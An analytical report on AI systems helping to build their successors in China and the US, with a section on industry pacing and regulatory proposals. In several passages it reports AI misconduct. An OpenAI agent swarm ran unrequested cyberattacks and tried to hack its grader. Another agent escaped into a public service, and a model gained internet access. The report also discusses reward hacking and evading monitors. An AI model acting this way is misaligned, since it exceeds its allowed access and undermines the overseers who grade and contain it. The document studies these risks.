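A Chinese developer that can neither rent enough chips nor learn from American models can still use its own models to help develop AI. Interest in this grew quickly in 2026. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told policymakers and investors at a Chinese technology forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year, as Chow reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026). American companies are pursuing the same idea and have published more figures about it. If AI can take over improving AI, the gap of about seven months between the two countries could widen or close quickly. If it mostly speeds up routine programming, it will affect costs more than it affects which country leads.

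### Three meanings of self-improvement

Companies use the term for three different activities. The most common is speeding up engineering. AI writes code, monitors training runs and tunes the software that runs on the chips, while people decide what to build and whether the result is good enough.

AI can also improve its own agent harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for long tasks. A harness consists of ordinary code and written instructions, so a model that can program can edit it. If an agent often repeats a failing command until it runs out of time, a few extra lines of code that detect the repetition will raise its score without changing the model's weights.

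The most ambitious use is having AI train its successor. The AI would choose the data, design and run the training, and judge the resulting model. The mathematician Jack Good described a similar idea in 1965, an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines.

In all three activities, improvement becomes recursive only if it lasts and helps with the next improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes recursive development from local improvement, such as a chatbot correcting one answer, and from persistent adaptation, such as an agent keeping notes for later tasks. Development becomes recursive when a system changes the procedures that generate, test or select future changes. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can include people, several AI systems and the chips they run on, not just one program rewriting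 itself. An increase in the share of work done by AI does not by itself show that such a loop exists.

Even a large gain from one round of improvement is weak evidence of how much later rounds will add. If every round made a laboratory 30% more productive, ten rounds would make it nearly 14 times as productive. But if the first round added 30% and each later round added half as much as the one before, productivity would never double.

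### A scale with five levels

*The Last AI Built by Humans* (Duan, Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring progress by how much of the process of improving AI is controlled by AI, whichever part of the system it changes. The 35 researchers come from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other, mostly Chinese, institutions. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the levels of the scale. The examples below are invented and concern a model that is bad at repairing large programs.

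| Level | What the AI controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out improvements that engineers designed | It runs the engineers' training plan and fixes errors on the way |
| 2 | Choosing how to improve | It decides to spend the next run on reinforcement learning |
| 3 | Choosing what new information or experience it needs | It builds thousands of practice repairs of the kind it fails |
| 4 | Adapting to changes after release | It notices that customers have switched programming languages and trains for the new one |
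| 5 | Improving the methods of improvement | It finds a better way to choose practice tasks, which its successor inherits |

According to *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, an article in the Chinese trade publication Leiphone, the researchers place most frontier developers' systems between levels 1 and 2. They find early forms of levels 3 and 4 in some fields, such as software engineering, and level 5 only in a few restricted laboratory prototypes.

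A system can change its own harness and still rank low on this scale if engineers designed the loop it follows. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai et al., 2026) applies the scale to its own method, in which a strong model writes a robot skill, tries it in simulation and repairs it. The paper claims the first three levels but not the fifth, because the model's weights, instructions and way of diagnosing faults never change.

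Duan and colleagues set safety conditions for genuine self-improvement. Before deploying an update, developers would need to establish in verified testing environments that it is safe and beneficial. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* adds that people would have to supervise successive rounds of improvement and would need a reliable way to distinguish greater capability from skill at exploiting weak tests. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the researchers also distinguish structural recursion from effective recursion. Recursion is structural if an inherited change controls a later round of improvement. It is effective only if an independent assessment finds that the change produces better successors on a comparable budget.

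Such conditions are hardest to meet at the top of the scale. At level 5, AI may also improve the test itself, so a rising score could simply mean that the test got easier. Someone has to keep the final test out of this process. Even then, the test becomes less reliable with use, because a developer who tries enough candidates on the same hidden questions will eventually find one that passes by luck.

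The researchers give no timetable. Kayla Blomquist of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious "last" model that humans built. This seems right, and it makes the scale more useful for comparing companies than for predicting a date.

### Speeding up the engineering

Z.ai has described the largest Chinese case. On 17 September Tang Jie wrote that an agent running on the company's GLM-5.3 model had spent two weeks building from scratch the software that serves customers a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 100,000 Chinese chips. Software of this kind divides the model among the chips, schedules requests and manages the key-value cache. Leiphone reports that the agent raised throughput, the number of tokens the cluster handles in a given time, to 3.2 times its initial level. Over six days the service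 processed more than 62 trillion tokens. The agent also stores successful optimisations as templates and reuses them when it meets similar bottlenecks.

The initial level was presumably that of an early working version, in which case the figure does not show that the agent tripled what good engineers would have achieved. Z.ai also reports a more informative result, that cost per token and use of the hardware reached the level of mainstream Nvidia chips. That is a considerable achievement on domestic hardware, though serving a finished model is easier than training one, and DeepSeek had found Chinese chips unacceptable for training a year earlier.

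ModelBest, a Chinese start-up whose researchers contributed to the five-level scale, says AI wrote a complete pretraining framework that matched Nvidia's Megatron-LM after eight hours and overtook it after two and a half days. The company estimates that three to five leading engineers would have needed at least six months. Leiphone reports that Moonshot has put an agent in charge of emergencies in its training cluster, which engineers used to have to get out of bed to handle. When a run becomes unstable, the agent picks the best match among 26 recovery plans from past incidents and restores an earlier state.

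The most detailed American figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 employees in its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

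Accounts differ on how good Claude's code is. Anthropic reports that many of its staff consider it roughly as good as human code, and that an automated reviewer reads every proposed change. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that the company's developers still have to check the code line by line because the model too often invents something that does not work. Both accounts could be true, since code can be good on average and still contain errors that cause serious problems if missed.

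OpenAI has given more examples than measurements. Its Codex team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to find bugs in the model's own training, manage its deployment and evaluate test results, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. The team was surprised by how much this sped up the work. OpenAI has also reported that AI improved chip designs by up to about 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the company as seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. In December 2025, OpenAI had already described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios's *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

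The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how independently it works. At Google, AI writes more than 75% of production code, Huxiu reports, but only 11.9% of code changes go through with little human interaction. An engineer can do much of the work on a function without writing any of its code, for example by asking for it and rejecting two versions before accepting the third.

### Improving the harness

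MiniMax calls M2.7 its first model "deeply participating in its own evolution". In the main experiment, MiniMax tasked M2.7 with improving a model's programming performance in an internal harness. For more than 100 rounds, without human help, M2.7 analyzed failed attempts, planned a change, edited the harness code, ran the tests, and kept or reversed the change. It found better settings for how randomly the model picks its next word, wrote more specific working instructions, and added a check for agents stuck in a loop. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on internal tests.

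The experiment changed the harness and settings but not the weights. The size of the gain is also unclear because MiniMax does not give the starting score. A 30% improvement could mean an increase from 50% to 65% of tasks, or from 10% to 13%.

A loop that keeps every change that raises the score will also keep some that raised it only by luck. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* gives an example in which a selection process has three independent chances to accept a worthless change, each with a probability of 1/4. The probability that it accepts at least one is 1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64, or about 58%. If each of 100 rounds carried a risk of only 1%, the probability would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Some of M2.7's changes, such as the loop check, are clearly useful, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But only a test on tasks not used in the loop could show how much of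 the gain is real, and MiniMax's post does not include one for this experiment.

Other groups have taken more care over this. Researchers from Tsinghua and Z.ai, including Tang Jie, built HarnessPro, in which one agent diagnoses weaknesses, another invents tests and others edit the harness, without access to the correct answers. Leiphone reports that the pass rate on difficult programming tasks rose while the cost of a task fell by 53%. Another system, RRSI, limits how much can change in one round and discards changes that seem to exploit a particular test. Huxiu reports that it beat ordinary harness evolution by up to 6.0 percentage points on the tasks it practised and up to 4.3 points on unfamiliar ones. Much of the improvement from such a loop can therefore carry over to new tasks, at least if developers design the loop for that.

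AIDE² is closer to strict recursion because it is a research agent that edits itself and uses the new version for the next round. Huxiu reports that the agent found seven successive improvements in eight days. On four sets of tasks outside this self-editing loop, it equalled or beat a research agent that human engineers had tuned for production use. Its designers acknowledge that they have not settled whether their self-improving method is better than a strong simple alternative.

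A loop may succeed just by trying often and keeping the best result. Bai and colleagues tested this with their robot skills. In all eight comparisons, repairing the previous version gave a better skill than rewriting it from scratch. But when they gave both approaches the same chance to pick the best of several attempts, repair won only five comparisons and lost three. Five of the seven skills that passed the final exam were first drafts that needed no repair. MiniMax reports no such comparison, so its 100 rounds may have achieved little more than a wide search would have.

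DeepSeek has worked on the infrastructure that such loops need. In August it published its harness, which consists of plug-ins that an agent can replace while running and restore if a change goes wrong. In September it presented DSec, a system with 30,000 processor cores that creates about three million sandboxes a day. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent can run programs without damaging anything else. Engineers used to set up many of these training environments by hand, but Leiphone reports that agents now help build them. This removes one bottleneck in training, but the number of sandboxes measures capacity and can't be used to predict how much better the next model will be.

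### Training a successor

According to Leiphone, no Chinese developer has yet dared to let AI really rewrite a base model's weights. Z.ai's plans go furthest. In August, Z.ai's Tang Jie described the future GLM-6.0 as a "fully self-trained" model. In September, the company said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising, or up to $3 billion, on its next GLM models and its "fully self-training system". Much of that money could go on training GLM by familiar methods. Tang thinks the main difficulty is getting a model to judge reliably when to stop, when to correct itself and how good its own training results are.

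MiniMax has a similar ambition, and expects self-improvement to move gradually towards full autonomy, with AI coordinating data, training and evaluation without human involvement. Anthropic describes the same possibility but warns that it could make losing control of AI more likely. It says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. Developers in the two countries disagree more about how worried to be than about where this work could lead.

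Researchers are already using AI in small experiments to improve how models are trained. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built ASI-Evolve, which proposes changes to a model's data, architecture or learning algorithm, tests them and uses the results to choose what to try next. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that the system found an attention mechanism that improved a benchmark score by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for a human design. These figures compare the size of the two gains, not the time they took, although New Atlas describes the result as improving nearly three times faster.

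In another experiment, a system called A-Evolve-Training modestly improved a 30-billion-parameter language model over four rounds, according to Live Science. Huxiu describes a more direct method, Self-Rewriting, in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights. The model improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models gained nothing or became worse. All these models are far smaller than Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and nobody has shown that the methods work on frontier models.

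Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety research: how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The solution also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

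In AI research, models are weakest at choosing what to work on. Anthropic examined 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked various models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. The 64% does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, and another Claude model judged the answers. The increase is therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

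ASI-Evolve has the same division of labour. One of its developers, Xu Weixian, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that humans always propose the initial purpose and the core ideas. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that this will change soon. He told Live Science that it was "nonsense" to expect AI to start generating better and better AIs by itself, since it would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself thoroughly in the real world. Anthropic responds to such doubts by arguing that most progress in AI is incremental. Developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Anthropic says Claude is already good at. If Anthropic is right, AI can speed up development without brilliant ideas of its own, as long as it has enough compute to try many ordinary ones.

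### Whether efficiency is a separate goal

Chinese developers often present self-improvement as a way to save resources. Duan and colleagues argue that it could shorten development and reduce the labour and compute needed to build a model. Leiphone interprets nearly everything DeepSeek has done, from compressed attention to its sandboxes, as reducing the compute that advanced AI requires. Saving resources sounds like a more modest aim than building ever more capable systems, and Chinese self-improvement would be less of a concern if the two were separate.

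They are hard to separate, because a laboratory can use the compute it saves for something else. As an invented example, suppose a company uses 80% of its chips to serve customers and 20% for research. If better software multiplies throughput by 3.2, as in Z.ai's case, the same customers need only 80 ÷ 3.2 = 25% of the chips. Research can then have 75%, which is 3.75 times as much as before. If lower prices doubled demand, customers would need 50%, and research would still have 2.5 times its original share. Research would gain chips unless demand grew as fast as throughput. Justin Lin's complaint that serving customers takes up most of Alibaba's resources suggests that Chinese laboratories would have plenty of uses for spare chips.

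Like DeepSeek's attention methods, cheaper computation speeds up reinforcement learning. It can also improve the performance of a finished model. If a task costs 53% less, as with HarnessPro, an agent can make two attempts for slightly less than one used to cost. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, at least one will succeed 75% of the time. When a program can check which attempt worked, as it often can in software, the customer gets a more capable system for the same money.

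Anthropic's own evidence makes the distinction even less clear. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic presents this as progress towards AI that can do research, but the task is to save compute, which is also what Z.ai's agent did. A frontier laboratory has already optimised its own training code, so Anthropic is unlikely to get a similar speedup when it trains the next Claude.

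Efficiency and capability are still somewhat different goals. Making a fixed model cheaper to run has a limit, because software cannot use more than 100% of a chip. If a cluster does useful calculations 30% of the time, perfect scheduling would make it at most 3.3 times as productive. Further gains would need a different algorithm or a better model. A company may also pass the savings on to customers or rent fewer chips. But Z.ai plans to put most of its new money into its next models and self-training, and leading models keep improving, so companies seem more likely to use efficiency gains to build more capable models than to settle for cheaper ones. Any limit on self-improvement that exempted efficiency would therefore leave out much of what drives capabilities.

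### How much faster development becomes

In MiniMax's reinforcement learning team, a researcher discusses an idea with the agent, which then searches the literature, prepares data, launches the experiment, monitors it and fixes faulty code. People step in for important decisions. MiniMax says M2.7 can handle 30 to 50% of this workflow.

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl devised to study parallel processors, gives the resulting gain:

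speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster it does that share. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before. If AI takes over work that took 30% of the original time and does it ten times faster, the job takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.37 times. If AI did its share instantly, the job would still take 0.7 of the original time.

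| Share of the time that AI takes over | AI is 4 times faster | AI is 10 times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |

MiniMax's figures therefore imply that the workflow became at most 1.4 to 2 times as fast. This assumes that the 30 to 50% is a share of working time, which MiniMax does not specify. If it is a share of the steps, and the agent handles the quick ones, the gain is smaller. The figure also covers only one team's routine, so the effect on the whole company would be smaller still. Saving up to half the time is valuable, but far short of having a model build its own successor.

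By the same formula, AI would have to take over at least 75% of the Anthropic researchers' former work for them to produce four times as much, even if it worked instantly, and about 83% if it worked ten times faster than they do. This may be possible in a company where some engineers no longer write any code. But an experiment that takes a week on the available chips still takes a week when Claude launches it, and somebody has to decide whether to believe the result. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

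Checking is also expensive when machines do it. RSI Tax, a study cited by Huxiu, found that verification made up 75 to 94% of the cost of self-improvement. Even if AI generated the improvements for free, the total cost would therefore fall by only 6 to 25%. This is one reason sandboxes and cheap automatic tests may matter more to DeepSeek and Moonshot than agents with better ideas.

Amdahl's law only describes how long a fixed piece of work takes, but AI also allows people to run several projects at once and do work they would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Total output can therefore grow by much more than the speedup calculated from Amdahl's law, though four years of work that nobody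 would otherwise have done is worth less to a laboratory than four years of its most important research.

### Whether it shows in the results

In October 2026 Google reported that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress from using AI in development, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and investment in the organisation. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

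The two statements could both be true. Kavukcuoglu was speaking about faster releases, and a company can release models more often without their capabilities improving any faster. Newer models may also have made the October finding out of date by the time of the interview. Or AI may have helped keep progress steady. If new ideas are getting harder to find, Google might have slowed down without it. Still, the October finding rests on measurements over time, while Kavukcuoglu's remark came in an interview, so the finding deserves more weight until Google publishes new measurements.

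No other developer, American or Chinese, has published a comparable test. Most of the other figures measure activity, such as lines of code, rounds of optimisation or sandboxes per day, or else the outcome of a single project. Anthropic at least repeats some of its tests with successive models and states the tests' weaknesses. The Chinese companies say more about how their systems work, but usually give only a single before-and-after comparison. Anthropic and the Chinese companies both have reasons to exaggerate. Z.ai's shares rose 8.3% on the day it announced its agent's work, and Leiphone reports that mentioning "self-training" in a business plan raises a start-up's valuation by at least a fifth. Chow notes that critics have dismissed Anthropic's warnings as marketing.

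On present evidence, AI saves developers in both countries a good deal of engineering time, but neither side has shown that this makes its models improve faster. If AI does start to speed up improvement, compute will probably determine which side gains more, because agents and their experiments need chips to run on. With a sixteenth of the compute, a Chinese laboratory can run only a sixteenth as many equally demanding agents and experiments. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told CNA that Chinese researchers are very good at squeezing performance out of scarce hardware, but that the constraints "do still bite". A company as small as DeepSeek would benefit from the extra labour that agents provide. But as AI does more of the research, a laboratory's progress will depend less on how many researchers it has and more on how many chips. That favours the Americans unless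 Chinese agents find ways to save compute that their rivals cannot copy.

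## What American developers say and do about slowing down

Anthropic has published more figures than its rivals about using AI to build AI, and its leaders have argued most prominently for slowing that process down. In June 2026, its co-founder Jack Clark and a colleague, Marina Favaro, urged a temporary slowdown in frontier AI development so that society could prepare, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, replied that Anthropic issues such warnings and then "race[s] ahead anyway". By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had held back some of their own work and proposed industry-wide limits. Both had also released stronger models, and Anthropic had sold $81 billion in shares.

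### Amodei's case for pacing

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind about the speed of development.

The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later found some support for this at Anthropic. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase.

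This is better evidence than counts of code written by AI, because it concerns results and comes from outsiders. But it covers one company, and the explanation is a judgement. In October Google reported no significant speed-up from using AI in development. OpenAI's measurements of its own models show a steep acceleration in 2026, but OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. So progress has probably accelerated at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is less clear that AI is the main cause.

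Amodei's second reason is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack into the program that graded its performance. The damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast, but the incident is still evidence that agents can behave this way. He notes that Anthropic and other companies have had similar but less severe incidents.

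Amodei also explains why he saw little value in a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study with the extra time. Today's models show the behaviour that safety researchers want to understand. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

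His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would need government support because competitors may not be legally allowed to make them on their own. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

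Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" during a slowdown, and he asks American policymakers to keep advanced chips from China, stop smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Under these proposals, American companies would slow down voluntarily while export controls slowed their Chinese competitors. In a television interview the next day, he said the hardest dilemma would come if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, as Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports.

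*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. The answers affect how much American companies can slow down. If a three-month lead is enough for safety, they can give up much more of their present lead for the sake of caution than if they need to keep nearly all of it.

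Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. He added that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the essay, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. These endorsements committed the other companies to almost nothing. President Trump rejected the idea within a day, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", so the second step was unlikely to get government help soon.

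### Five principles for a law

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles that would apply only to frontier developers, not to smaller companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out each principle.

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
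2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help to improve later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
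5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first two principles cover internal use because that is where AI research takes place. A developer can use a model to help develop its successor months before any customer has access to the model, so a law that covered only releases would apply too late.

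The waiting period is Amodei's "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He describes a spectrum that runs from AI tuning the arithmetic on a chip, which companies have allowed for years, to a model building its successor without human intervention or understanding. He considers the latter "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company and thinks AI may become capable of it soon. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helps build another, without banning any type of research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from accelerating out of control.

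Someone would still have to decide which work improves future models. Safety research is exempt, but a better method for making a model follow instructions also makes the model a better product. Efficiency work is also hard to classify, because the chips it frees can be used for research.

The fifth principle does not yet set numerical thresholds. Amodei would leave them to a qualified agency such as CAISI, an approach he prefers to a cap on compute. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project disagrees and favours limiting the compute that companies may spend on AI research. He supports giving the government power to block models, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still poor. A regulator can measure compute more easily than it can judge whether safeguards are good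 enough, but a compute cap still allows capability gains from better methods.

### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Amodei worries mainly about systems that misbehave or that people misuse. Altman and Brockman add that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it.

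They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for this measure on 22 November. To calculate it, a developer gives a model text it did not see in training and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each actual next token. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens.

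On OpenAI's own test, which uses its internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5. This small drop matters because a model needs a good deal of understanding to predict the few tokens in a program that are hard to predict. Pachocki says that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and he doesn't know what the next ones will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit for loss and not to go below it until they have, for example, a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

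Pachocki acknowledges that companies' scores are hard to compare because they use different test data. He also acknowledges that a low loss does not correspond to any task people care about, and that reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without lowering its loss. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports similar doubts from Google DeepMind researchers and Microsoft's AI chief, and notes that Pachocki does not set a first limit or a date. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check the published scores because the test text is OpenAI's private code.

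Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the losses of successive Claude models. He praised OpenAI for sharing its data but argued that pretraining loss was not enough as a measure, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing it. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

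| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. That gap equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate on Epoch's index. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

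Kaplan also expects a limit on the loss to change what companies do. They could manipulate the loss figure or rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed tasks can teach agents to chase scores instead of doing what people want. By SemiAnalysis's projections, OpenAI and Anthropic have already moved toward more reinforcement learning.

His examples, however, are mostly from 2024 and 2025, when pretraining was improving slowly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining despite being almost three years apart, and that the loss has fallen a long way since. A perplexity limit would have missed most of the progress up to late 2025, but it would restrict some of OpenAI's current work. OpenAI also never proposed using such a limit alone. Kaplan's preferred combination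 includes capability tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research. He would also keep embedded evaluators and a wait before a model helps to build its successor.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree more about who should decide. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI relies on an agreement between laboratories and does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke a limit. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a law because, he argues, one company that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

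### What the companies have held back

OpenAI was the first to pause work. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident eight days later, so the two were probably connected. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* attributes this pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links it to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent got into a public chatbot service during a training task.

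In their November proposal, Altman and Brockman cite the September pause as a costly safety decision that OpenAI made without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. The pause probably was costly, but it was a response to a containment failure, which they do not mention. It is therefore weaker evidence of how readily OpenAI would slow down if nothing had gone wrong.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It says no incident prompted the delay, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continues, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning,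 pretraining and running models, and is moving more than 100 others. Staff have found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

Anthropic is also trying out its own waiting period. For 14 days after training ends, a model that advances the frontier may not work on making later models more capable. It may help with security and safety research during that time once staff have confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

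Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Freedom Bunker reports that releases will resume when the company is better at flagging misuse. The pause protects the public from misuse of the new models, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that holding models back before release is not pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company.

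OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay are hard to compare by length because they stopped different amounts of work. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its best models, but for only 11 days. Anthropic has put off one large training run for at least 42 days while other research continues. Kaplan's argument against OpenAI's measure also applies to Anthropic's delay. If reinforcement learning can add 22 points to a model's score at the same pretraining loss, Anthropic could make its existing models considerably more capable before January.

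Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced any comparable pause or waiting period. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", but Google has not publicly restricted the use of new models in its research. Google's release schedule does not visibly reflect Hassabis's support for pacing, although the company may have taken steps it has not disclosed.

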